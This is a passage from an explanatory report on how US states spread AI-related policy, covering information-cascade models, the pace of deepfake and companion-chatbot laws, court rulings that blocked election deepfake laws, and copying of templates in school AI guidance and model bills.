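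Politics makes the problem worse. In the model, governments with extreme views stick to their preferred policy whatever the results, while evidence can sway moderates. So states with similar politics will tend to move in the same direction at the same time, even in isolation. Volden found that states followed others like themselves, which we would expect if they were learning from each other but might also see if they weren't.

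Volden, Ting and Carpenter suggested ways to tell the two apart, but their methods rely on subtle differences in who adopts what and when, which are hard to detect in real data. Random assignment separates the two more cleanly. Mayors deciding alone could not have produced the difference between the invited and uninvited towns in Brazil. But nobody can assign state laws at random, and the Brazilian mayors were learning from researchers rather than from another town's experience.

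### How reasonable copying can spread a mistake

Copying a policy without evidence that it works can be rational. If ten states have adopted a rule, they presumably had their reasons, and a legislator might sensibly treat their decisions as a clue that the rule is a good one. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) how this reasoning can lead a whole population to the wrong answer.

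Suppose a rule is equally likely to be good or bad, and states decide one at a time whether to adopt it. Each state does its own study, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier states decided but not what their studies found.

The first state has only its own study, so it follows that study. The second state can infer from the first state's choice what the first study found. If its own study agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two studies cancel out, and it tosses a coin.

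Now suppose the first two states have both adopted the rule, and the third state's study comes out against it. The first state must have had a favourable study. The second probably did too, though it may have decided by coin toss. Together, the three pieces of evidence give a 57% chance that the rule is good, so the third state adopts it despite its own study.

The fourth state can work out that the third would have adopted the rule whatever its study found, so it learns nothing from the third adoption. The fourth state is therefore in the same position as the third was, and it adopts the rule too, as does every state after it. This is an information cascade. If the first two states reject the rule, every later state rejects it too.

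There are three possible outcomes after two states:

| Outcome | How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade on the right choice | Both studies right (49%), or only the first right and the coin toss follows it (10.5%) | 59.5% |
| Cascade on the wrong choice | Both studies wrong (9%), or only the first wrong and the coin toss follows it (10.5%) | 19.5% |
| No cascade yet | The two states make different choices | 21% |

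In the last case the two decisions cancel out, and the next pair of states starts over. A cascade always begins eventually, so the chance that it settles on the wrong choice is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%.

A single state relying on its own study would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching each other has barely helped. If all 50 states had published their studies and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 500 times. Instead, after the first few decisions, the remaining studies didn't affect any state's choice. Every state in the model reasons correctly, but this is still emulation because none of them sees how the rule turned out.

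Parts of the model fit legislatures well. Legislatures act in sequence, and they can see which states have passed a law much more easily than they can see why. When a law spreads quickly, most adopters also have to decide before there are any results, as in the model.

Other assumptions of the model fit legislatures badly. Legislatures hold public hearings and publish analyses of bills, so their reasons aren't entirely private, although someone in another state has to read them. They can also pass a weaker version or amend the law later, whereas the model allows only a single yes-or-no choice. A rejection is harder to see than an adoption, since a bill that dies in committee may never have had a proper hearing. That could make a wrong cascade towards adopting a law more likely than one towards rejecting it.

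The assumption that studies are equally good and independent is also doubtful. If everyone believes that the first state's study is right 80% of the time and their own only 70%, the second state will follow the first when their studies disagree, instead of tossing a coin. A large state with many experts could therefore start a cascade by itself, and at 80% accuracy that cascade would be wrong one time in five. If the same lobbyist briefs every legislature, 50 studies may contain little more information than one.

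In the model, all states also want the same thing, but American states don't. If Democratic and Republican states each watched only their own side, there would be two separate cascades. With studies that are still right 70% of the time, the two sides would settle on opposite choices about 37% of the time even if the same choice were right for both, and to an outsider this would look like a disagreement about values.

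A cascade is fragile, though, because so little evidence supports it. Suppose 30 states have adopted the rule and someone publishes an evaluation that finds it doesn't work. Even if that evaluation is no more reliable than one state's private study, it is enough to make the next state follow its own study instead of copying the others. Publishing results early could therefore do a lot of good, if legislators are as willing to change course as the model assumes.

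### When governments have learned

The clearest cases of learning involve outcomes such as the number of uninsured children, unemployment and tax payments. Governments already measured these and broadly agreed on whether each should rise or fall. They have no comparable measure of whether an AI law prevents rare disasters or makes chatbots less manipulative.

In Volden's study of children's insurance, evidence of success had more influence on changes that lowered a programme's cost than on changes that raised it. It also had more influence on changes made by legislatures than on those made by administrative agencies.

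Governments adopt a policy that works more readily if they already do something similar. When DellaVigna and colleagues re-analysed the Brazilian data, they found that the research session had more influence on towns that were already sending some kind of message to taxpayers. They caution that another model could also explain this finding, but the finding matches what happened in the American cities.

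A trusted source can overcome some political resistance to a lesson. The Brazilian mayors heard about the research from an association of municipalities that they already trusted. In the survey experiments by Butler and his co-authors, officials ideologically opposed to a policy became more willing to learn about it when the description emphasised its success, or when they were told that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Supporters of the policy were less interested in learning from cities run by the other party. So a finding from California may well persuade officials in Texas, but it would probably help if Utah, which is also run by Republicans, had tried the rule first.

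## How fast have deepfake and chatbot laws spread?

Since 2024, American states have passed laws on deepfakes and chatbots at several times the usual rate. Deepfakes are AI-generated images, audio or video of people doing or saying things they never did. States have mostly passed separate laws on fake media about election candidates and fake sexual images of real people. More recently, they have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship with the user.

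The election laws are also an unusually good test of whether states learn from each other, because federal judges struck down two of them and published their reasons while other states were still deciding what to do.

### Election deepfakes: from five states to 31

Texas passed the first law on election deepfakes in June 2019, and California followed in October. Public Citizen, a campaign group that supports such laws, lists the month each later state acted in its *Tracker*. The table below counts each state once, in the year it first banned deceptive AI media about candidates or required a label on it. The last column gives the adoption hazard.

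| Year | States without a law at the start | First laws | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 2020–2022 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| 2023 | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| 2024 | 45 | 15 | 33% |
| 2025 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 2026, to mid-June | 24 | 5 | 21% |

These laws spread slowly for the first five years. A state without a given law had, on average, about a 2% chance of adopting it each year, less than half the 5% that DellaVigna and Kim found for state laws in recent decades. From 2024 the average was 26%.

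Legislative calendars probably delayed some of the 2025 adoptions. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota passed laws that year, and their legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so none met in regular session in 2024.

The table's total of 31 leaves out a Pennsylvania law from 2025 and a Massachusetts law that expired about ten weeks after it passed. That total agrees with the National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figures for the summer of 2026, as reported in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*, are 29 laws in effect and two, in California and Hawaii, that courts had permanently blocked. Other counts differ by a few states. In May 2025, Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* called Montana the 25th state, which is right only if the expired Massachusetts law is included. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United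 States, 2019* gives 28 states in January 2026, compared with 26 by the method used here. On any of these counts, most of the adoptions came after the start of 2024.

### Sexual deepfakes reach nearly every state

Laws against sexual deepfakes also began in 2019 and have spread further. *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, starts with Virginia, which added deepfakes to its existing "revenge porn" law. It lists eight more states that had acted by the end of 2023.

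By January 2025, 32 states had deepfake laws, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). The count rose to 45 by July and 46 by the following January. In one year, 14 of the 18 remaining states passed a law, which is an annual hazard of 78%. The hazard for breach notification laws, one of the fastest precedents, peaked at 45%.

Ballotpedia counts any state with a law on making or distributing sexual deepfakes, whether the law protects children, adults or both. It listed 33 states as protecting both in July 2025, but 18 six months later. Fifteen states are unlikely to have repealed a law in that time, so Ballotpedia probably reclassified some of them. Its total of 46 states is therefore safer to use than the breakdown.

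Laws against intimate deepfakes were easy to pass because most states already banned sharing intimate pictures without consent. MultiState notes that legislators could amend those bans to mention AI. This fits the inertia that DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities.

Congress acted after most of the states had. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the person's consent, punishable by up to two years in prison. According to Intelligibberish's *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed* (2026), platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty that began on 19 May 2026. Early reports are mixed. Advocates told Axios that platforms were removing posts inconsistently, and they expected proper enforcement to require lawsuits.

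Some states have since targeted the tools that make the images. In May 2026, by a vote of 197 to 1, Minnesota banned AI "nudification", which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Elon Musk's company xAI sued five days before the ban was due to start, and a judge twice refused to suspend the ban. In the second ruling, the judge reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

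### Companion chatbots: twelve states or fifteen

Chatbot laws are newer, and how many there are depends on what counts as one. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists five states that passed laws specifically about chatbots in 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. Some are narrow, such as Utah's, which is about mental health chatbots.

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) uses a stricter test. It counts laws that combine a few duties towards all users, typically disclosing that the chatbot is an AI and responding to talk of self-harm, with extra protections for children. In June 2026 it found 11 states with such a law, of which only New York and California had acted in 2025. MultiState reported 12 that month but named the same 11. Hawaii's bill was then awaiting the governor's signature. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026)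 lists it as signed, which brings the strict count to 12 and the broad count to 15.

The speed of adoption is about the same under either definition. Ten states joined in 2026, which was 21% of the states still without a law under the strict definition and 22% under the broad one. The year's total may be higher, because Michigan and Pennsylvania had each passed a bill through one chamber when Gluck and Fryc compiled their list.

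Here are the three kinds of law beside the pace that a constant 5% hazard would produce:

| Kind of law | Years since the first law | States | States at a 5% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | 7 | 31 | 16 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 6 | 46 | 14 |
| Companion chatbots (strict count) | 1 | 12 | 3 |

All three are well ahead, though, like the laws in the historical data, they are in the table partly because they spread.

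### What set off the rush

People were making sexual deepfakes by 2017, some time before most states acted. Making them took skill until 2022, when companies released image generators that anyone could use. Researchers cited by MultiState found 113,000 deepfakes uploaded to 35 sexual deepfake websites in the first nine months of 2023, 54% more than in all of 2022.

For the election laws, the other trigger was the 2024 presidential race. In late 2023, MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws (Manipulated Media)* (2023) described legislators trying to act before the election and cited AI-generated material from Argentina's presidential election as a recent example. Then, in January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. All 15 of that year's first laws passed before election day. But the election can't fully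 explain the spread, because the hazard stayed around 20% in 2025 and 2026.

Lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers drove the chatbot laws. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others, as Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026) reports. By early 2026 there were 13 such cases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and many of the new bills addressed the same complaints, such as chatbots that encourage emotional dependence or have no parental controls.

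Support from both parties let the laws spread across the country. Of the 174 deepfake laws that Ballotpedia counted from 2019 to mid-2025, states under full Republican control passed 80 and states under full Democratic control passed 69. DellaVigna and Kim's results for the 2010s suggest that a law that began in California would have had trouble in Republican states. Democrats introduced 53% of the chatbot bills in early 2026 and Republicans 46%. Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Georgia passed chatbot laws in the same half-year as Oregon and Washington.

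Election deepfakes divided the parties somewhat more. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes these laws, found in *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) that 83% of the votes cast on five states' bills that spring were in favour. All but one of the votes against came from Republicans. Virginia's Republican governor vetoed both versions of the state's bill.

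### Why judges blocked the election laws

In September 2024 California's governor signed AB 2839, which took effect immediately and banned knowingly distributing deceptive AI media about candidates in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos with AI, sued the same day, and 15 days later Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law. He made the block permanent in August 2025, and the state appealed.

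His reasons are in the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The law applied only to speech about elections, and only to fakes that might harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result, so a fake that made a candidate look good was legal. American courts presume such a law is unconstitutional unless the state shows that it has a compelling reason and has restricted speech no more than necessary.

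Mendez accepted that California had a compelling reason to protect elections, but not that it had used the least restrictive means. He also rejected the state's comparison with defamation and fraud, because AB 2839 punished speech that was merely likely to cause harm. The law allowed parody only with a label, which in his view "would kill the joke". A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down because he found that it conflicted with the federal law protecting websites from liability for what their users post.

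In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the state's deepfake law in *Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), a case brought by a satirical website. The law had looked safer because it allowed any deepfake that carried a label, but the label on a video had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest text. Judge Shanlyn Park found that Hawaii could have answered false claims with true ones, taught voters to recognise deepfakes, or enforced its existing laws. The state's expert agreed that education would help and objected mainly to the cost.

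The ruling also gives some reason to doubt that Hawaii carefully evaluated the experience of the states that went before it. Park noted that the legislative history did not show whether legislators had considered milder alternatives. The evidence before her also did not show whether they had looked at deepfakes that had affected elections in Hawaii or anywhere else. But court records are incomplete, so legislators may have studied more than the lawyers filed.

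The most recent setback came in Montana, which also requires labels. A political committee had used AI to add pride flags and pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers, as AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* describes. Three candidates complained, and the state's campaign regulator began investigating. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters blocked the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, a former Republican legislator. The law still applies to everyone else, but the ruling cleared the way for the advertisements the two had planned for the general election, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*.

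Minnesota's outright ban has lasted longer, though no court has approved it. An appeals court left it in force in February 2026 because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

These cases tested whether the laws were constitutional, not whether they protected voters. In the Hawaii case, the expert evidence quoted in the ruling was about deepfakes and misinformation in general, not the effects of Hawaii's law. R Street says there is little evidence that AI affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared. The new laws may have deterred deepfakes, or the danger may have been smaller than it looked. The election doesn't show which explanation is right, since 30 states had no such law and nothing in R Street's account suggests that they fared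 worse.

### Did other states take notice?

States kept passing election deepfake laws after the court rulings. Six states passed their first law in 2025, after Mendez's initial order, and five more did so in 2026, after both that order and the Hawaii ruling. Perhaps more would have acted without the rulings, but states without a law were no less likely to pass one in 2026 than in 2025. If legislators were learning from the courts, then, the later laws should be written differently from the earlier ones.

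It is harder to tell whether states changed the texts of their laws after California's defeat. R Street suggested in 2025 that most states preferred labels to bans partly because of worries about free speech, and the defeat seemed to support those worries. But most states already preferred labels before it. Of the first 20 states on R Street's count, 17 required labels and three banned deepfakes outright. Of the 11 that acted in 2025 and 2026, ten required labels and one, Maryland, chose a ban. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Maryland among four states whose bans apply even to labelled deepfakes. At the earlier rate, one or two of the 11 would have chosen bans.

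A Maryland bill that failed in 2025 would have treated deceptive deepfakes as a form of fraud, in an attempt to satisfy the courts. R Street considered the idea thoughtful but doubted that the bill would survive a legal challenge.

The best evidence of learning comes from Vermont, where a Senate committee first heard a labelling bill in January 2025. A year later, as the committee considered changes to the bill, the legislature's lawyer added the full California ruling to the committee's papers. By then, Reason Foundation's *Vermont attempts to regulate political AI deepfakes* had also used the California case to criticise the bill. The version the governor signed in March 2026 exempts satire and parody, which California had required to carry a label. Its fines apply to people who break the law "knowingly and intentionally" (Vermont Legislature, 2026), whereas Hawaii's law had covered recklessness.

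That fits learning well but doesn't prove it. Other states' bills had exempted satire a year earlier, so Vermont may have borrowed the exemption or had it in mind from the start. Legislators also had another reason to be careful. Citizen Portal's *Senate committee tweaks S.23 on synthetic election media* reports that the bill's House sponsor asked senators to make it as specific as possible, citing a presidential order that had set up a task force to review state AI laws. A change made for that reason would be closer to coercion than to learning.

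If Vermont did learn from California, it did so in just under 18 months, from the signing of California's law to the signing of its own. It happened that quickly mainly because Kohls sued on the first day. Opponents of a law have a strong incentive to find out quickly whether it is legal, and a judge has to answer them in public, but nobody has a comparable incentive to find out whether the law works.

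States that passed a law after the rulings may still have learned from them. A federal district judge's decision doesn't bind courts in other states, and a legislature might reasonably expect a better result from judges in its own state or from a narrower law. Some of the 19 states without a law may also have held back because of what they learned from other states. Alaska's legislature, for instance, removed an election deepfake provision from a bill in 2026, but Public Citizen's list doesn't give the reason.

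Axios describes both losing states as trying approaches that don't single out elections. Hawaii passed a law in 2026 against using deepfakes of people in advertisements without their consent, which looks like a response to its defeat. California's alternative is a general duty to disclose AI-generated images, but the governor signed that law in September 2024, before Mendez's first order. It can't have been a lesson from the case, although it may now serve some of the same purposes as the law California lost.

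### Copying chatbot laws before the first reports

With the chatbot laws, the dates alone rule out most learning about results:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs its companion chatbot law |
| 1 January 2026 | The law's main duties begin |
| March 2026 | Oregon and Washington pass similar laws |
| June 2026 | The strict count reaches 11 states |
| 10 September 2026 | California's governor signs a second chatbot law |
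| 28 October 2026 | New York's governor signs a second chatbot law |
| 1 July 2027 | Companies' first annual reports under California's first law fall due |

Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the two states as following California's lead. They enacted their laws less than three months after California's duties took effect and more than a year before its first reports. A legislature that meets only in the first half of the year could not act on those reports until 2028. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that New York's original law doesn't require reports.

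Researchers could learn very little from three months of data about the laws' effect on suicide, the harm that worries legislators most, because suicide is rare and has many causes. They could check sooner whether chatbots gave out crisis helpline numbers as the laws require, but that would only show that companies were complying.

The details of the laws suggest that legislators copied from each other. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that all 11 states in the June count require chatbots to remind at least some users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. States reacting separately to the same lawsuits might all have decided to require reminders, but they would be less likely to choose the same interval. The states differ mainly over children. Most use three hours for them too, but Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders.

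Legislators had evidence about the problem. They could learn from court filings how a chatbot came to keep a lonely teenager talking for months, but not whether a reminder every three hours would have helped.

The first two states have already gone beyond their first laws. California's second law, described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It limits how long children can talk to a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents if a child seems at risk of self-harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law. It also requires an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Auditors might produce better evidence than companies' own reports.

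New York's second law bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Companies will also have to check users' ages, as LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Both states may be right that their first laws were too weak, but they decided this before measuring the laws' effects. New York's first law will also be harder to assess once the new bans start on 1 January 2027, because any later change in how children fare could come from either law.

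## Do states learn from each other or copy the same templates?

Chatbot laws in 11 states include the three-hour reminder, which suggests that legislators copied it, but it doesn't show where each of them found it. They may have studied an earlier state's law, or they may have used a template, which is ready-made text that several governments adapt. A template can come from a company, campaign group, association or earlier law. The difference matters because officials who have tried a rule can say how it went, unlike a group that has only written one.

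Borrowing is easier to trace in AI guidance for schools, because its authors often name their sources. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collects guidance from education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico. The guidance advises schools on matters such as plagiarism, student privacy and buying AI products, and is not legally binding. Oregon published the first in August 2023, so 35 states acted within about three years. If each remaining state had a 5% chance of following Oregon each year, the typical rate for recent state laws, only about seven would have done so in that time. However, an education department can publish advice without a vote in the legislature.

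### Who cites whom

The 36 documents total 1,539 pages. Memon and colleagues searched them for links and for the names of organisations, laws and other states. After discarding irrelevant matches, such as links to a state's own website, they had 5,351 references to 328 sources.

To find citations between states, one of the researchers read each passage that seemed to mention another state's work. Repeated mentions of the same state in one document counted once. That left 61 citations in 21 documents. The other 15 documents cited no other state.

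| How the document used another state's work | Citations |
|---|---|
| Footnote or entry in a reference list | 36 |
| Item in a list of resources | 17 |
| Borrowed or adapted material | 8 |
| Recommendation to follow the other state | 0 |
| Comparison with the other state | 0 |

Of the 61 citations, 53 only pointed readers to another state's work. The other eight borrowed from that work. North Carolina and Ohio, for example, used Washington's "Human–AI–Human" model, in which a person starts and finishes any task done with AI. North Dakota built on North Carolina's roadmap for introducing AI. At least four of the eight borrowed from Washington, and the researchers disclose that the study's first author helped write that state's guidance.

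Memon and colleagues conclude that states learn from one another, mostly from a few that published early. That is true if learning means finding out what another state has written, but it is much less clear that anyone learned from another state's results. A citation is decent evidence that officials knew of a document, but they may not have read it closely. Even when they borrowed a model, they may have chosen it because it was clear or came from a respected department. The two empty rows in the table add to the doubt, because an official who had weighed one state's experience against another's might well have mentioned the comparison.

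States may not have had many results to learn from. The researchers left the guidance's effects on classrooms to future work and cite a 2026 survey in which only 18% of educators said they had received formal guidance on AI from school administrators. In many schools, then, the advice had probably not reached teachers.

States can also learn from each other without citing each other. Officials talk at conferences and on the phone, and someone who studies Oregon's guidance and decides against it has no reason to cite it. The study covers only the latest version of each document, so it can't show what a department changed after seeing another state's results. Early documents have had longer to collect citations, but that doesn't fully explain the differences, since California was the second state to publish and only four others cited it.

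### One template in many states

States cited TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes a guidance toolkit for schools, far more than they cited any other state. It appears in 28 of the 36 documents (78%), as many as the U.S. Department of Education and one fewer than the main federal law on student privacy. The next most cited nonprofits were Code.org, which promotes computer science teaching, and Digital Promise, with 16 documents each. The three are hardly independent sources, since Code.org helped launch TeachAI and all three wrote the toolkit together.

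Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Memon and colleagues also looked for unacknowledged copying by counting identical ten-word phrases across the documents, and found 6,239. These phrases overlap, so a copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, and about 69 such passages would be enough to produce the total. A second test, which compares the meaning of sentences, found 88 nearly identical ones. Neither count shows who copied whom, and two states that quoted the same federal law would also share phrases.

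TeachAI supplied the text in a few of the 28 states behind the 78% figure, but most also drew on a wide range of other material. Two-thirds of the 328 sources appear in only one document. Of the named contributors whose employer was given, 71% came from schools, school districts and state education departments, and 8% came from nonprofits.

Memon and colleagues made 16 comparisons between what states' guidance covered and the states' populations, resources and politics, and found no statistically significant difference in 15 of them. If each state had designed its guidance around its own schools, the topics should vary more with these circumstances. States that discussed rural or underserved schools were, if anything, less rural than the others, with a median rural population share of 16.6% compared with 28.1%. Wyoming, the least populous state, didn't specifically address rural schools at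 all.

Native enrolment was the exception, with a median share of 10.3% in the five states whose guidance addressed tribal or Indigenous communities, compared with 0.4% elsewhere. A gap that large is unlikely to have arisen by chance, even among 16 comparisons. However, Alaska was not one of the five, despite its large share of Native students.

These comparisons could easily miss moderate differences, because there are only 36 documents and a passing mention of a topic counts as much as a whole chapter. Three of the topics (privacy, academic integrity and biased algorithms) appear in 35 of the 36 documents, which leaves almost no variation to explain. A shared template could have produced this similarity, but so could federal privacy law or students in every state starting to use the same chatbots for homework.

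### Why party matters in some AI studies

DellaVigna and Kim found that party control has become the best predictor of how state laws spread, so the lack of a party pattern is surprising. Studies of AI legislation have reached different conclusions.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution analysis of 385 state AI bills, examines which combinations of conditions went with many bills or few. States tended to have many bills if they had a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or high incomes and a Democratic governor. Republican-leaning states tended to have few, as did states that were both older and poorer. Denford and colleagues describe a lack of money and expertise as one barrier to AI legislation and ideology as another.

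Their study counts bills introduced, whether or not they passed. Bills are easy to introduce, so the count partly reflects how busy a legislature is. The pattern also has exceptions. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) ranked 43 states by their number of AI bills in 2023 and 2024. Republican-controlled Texas came seventh, and Virginia, where control was divided, came fifth.

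Party looks less important in an earlier study of laws that passed. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt an AI law, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. Full Democratic control didn't predict whether a state introduced AI bills, although states that voted more heavily for Donald Trump introduced fewer.

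Parinandi and colleagues found a clearer party gap in how individual legislators voted. On bills to protect consumers, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. They found no clear gap on other AI bills, many of which were meant to promote economic growth.

| Study | What it measured | Link to party |
|---|---|---|
| Denford and colleagues | AI bills introduced | Strong |
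| Parinandi and colleagues | AI laws passed, 2018–2022 | Weak |
| Parinandi and colleagues | Votes on consumer protection bills | Republicans about 16 points less likely to vote yes |
| Parinandi and colleagues | Votes on other AI bills | No clear link |
| Memon and colleagues | Topics in school guidance | No clear link |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Denford and colleagues studied which states try to legislate, whereas the school study covers only states that had already published guidance and compares what they put in it. It therefore can't show whether party kept any of the 15 states it leaves out from acting. Education officials also wrote the guidance without having to win votes in a legislature, and it doesn't bind any company.

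That last difference may matter most, because the parties seem to disagree mainly about restricting business. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) counted 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Thirty states had passed at least one on education, but only 12 had passed laws that specifically regulated those who develop or deploy AI.

Parinandi and colleagues also tested for diffusion directly and found that a state was no more likely to pass an AI law after a neighbour or an ideologically similar state had done so. This is weak evidence against copying, since there were only 27 laws and they had little in common. For example, Colorado restricted insurers' use of discriminatory algorithms, while Utah set up a partnership between universities and businesses, so one law was unlikely to have inspired the other.

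### National groups as the laboratories

Memon and colleagues present their findings as an example of a broader argument by the legal scholars Tyler and Gerken (2021) in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*. Tyler and Gerken point out that state officials are badly placed to invent policies, which is what Brandeis pictured a courageous state doing. They have small budgets, short sessions and little specialist help, and voters may punish them for a failure more than they reward a success. Waiting for another state to invent a policy and then copying it is also much cheaper.

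Yet states keep producing new policies, which Tyler and Gerken attribute largely to national organisations. Interest groups, activists and donors supply the research, bill text and talking points, and press hesitant legislators. In this account, national groups run the policy experiments more than state officials do. Such groups push their policy wherever they have allies, so they have little reason to fit it to local conditions or to choose places where it would get a fair test.

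The best-studied source of template bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with companies to write model bills. In a 1995 newsletter, it called its task forces "public policy laboratories". Legislators paid $50 a year to belong and companies paid thousands. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, used leaked ALEC records to count 231 enactments of its bills in 1995. He estimated that a state would enact 14 of them if its legislators spent the least time on policy work, and about two if they spent the most. Conservative states with weak legislatures relied on ALEC most.

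*How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) examined whether states copied interest groups or each other. It compared the texts of laws limiting insurance cover for abortion, and of "stand your ground" laws on the use of force in self-defence. The researchers scored each pair of texts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for closer matches, and linked each state to the source its law most resembled. Oklahoma's self-defence law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model bill. For both subjects, the most central source was an interest group, not another state. But the researchers chose subjects on which a group was promoting a model bill, so their results can't show how common this pattern is.

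In a much larger search, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills with known model texts. They found that over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from a model, and more than 2,100 of these became law. The copied bills were only about 1% of those searched. The method missed bills that reworded a model's ideas, but the figures still don't support a claim that national groups write most state laws. Tyler and Gerken make a narrower argument about many of the most important and nationally contested policies.

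The same investigation found that one lawyer had testified for ALEC's bill on asbestos lawsuits in at least 13 states. In several of them, legislators weren't told that he belonged to ALEC. Much of the evidence at these hearings came from one interested source, so the hearings were less independent checks on the policy than they seemed.

### When a template is worth copying

Templates can still be useful. Charles Siler, who used to work for a group that promotes model bills, told the reporters that whether a template is good depends on the idea and the people pushing it. States have used model bills to make voting easier for members of the military and to increase penalties for human trafficking. A small education department with no AI specialist could spend months writing its own explanation of federal privacy law and produce a worse one than TeachAI's. That law is the same in every state,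 so states would gain little from writing 50 separate explanations.

A template can also contain tested knowledge. Suppose the association that told Brazilian mayors about tax reminders had also given them the wording from the Peruvian trial. A town that copied it would have been using the results of an experiment it could never have afforded, and rewriting the letter to suit local taste might have made it less effective. The mayor wouldn't need to understand the trial as long as someone at the association did.

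States can learn from a copied law only if someone has tested it before the text spreads. Florida passed its stand-your-ground law in 2005, and ALEC had a model bill based on it the same year, too soon for anyone to know much about the law's effects. "Right to Try" laws, which let terminally ill people seek experimental drugs, spread to 41 states from a model bill, even though the national drug regulator already ran a programme for such patients and approved more than 90% of requests.

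*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) examined nearly 400 bills on 12 policies and found that legislatures with fewer resources copied more text from earlier adopters. A shortage of money for staff seemed the most likely cause, though the evidence was inconclusive. The states that most need a template are therefore also the least able to check it for errors. Copied errors can defeat a bill. Missouri's governor vetoed one because it cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake that legislators had copied from an ALEC model.

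If 20 states use the same template, researchers can pool their results, which helps when the harm the law targets is rare. But they can't tell whether different wording would have worked better unless another state tries it.

Organisations that publish AI policy templates may help most by keeping them up to date. One well-staffed organisation could follow the evidence and revise its template, sparing dozens of departments the same work. The revision helps only if those departments update their own copies, and just 47% of the school documents commit to a regular review. Only eight of the 36 documents discuss AI companions, and most of those were published or updated in 2026.

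## Why did three states pass nearly the same frontier AI law within ten months?

California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical frontier AI laws, which regulate the developers of the most capable models. This is mostly because New York's governor persuaded legislators to replace their own bill with California's text, and leading AI developers then supported much the same text in Illinois. California's governor signed the first law in September 2025, and Illinois's governor signed the third in July 2026. By then, no state was yet due to report on how its law was working.

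Three adoptions in just over nine months is an ordinary pace. For recent state laws, a state that hasn't yet adopted one typically has a 5% chance of doing so each year. At that rate, about two of the other 49 states would have followed California in that time, and two did. Deepfake and chatbot laws spread much faster. The frontier laws are unusual because they share so much of their wording.

### From a veto to a template

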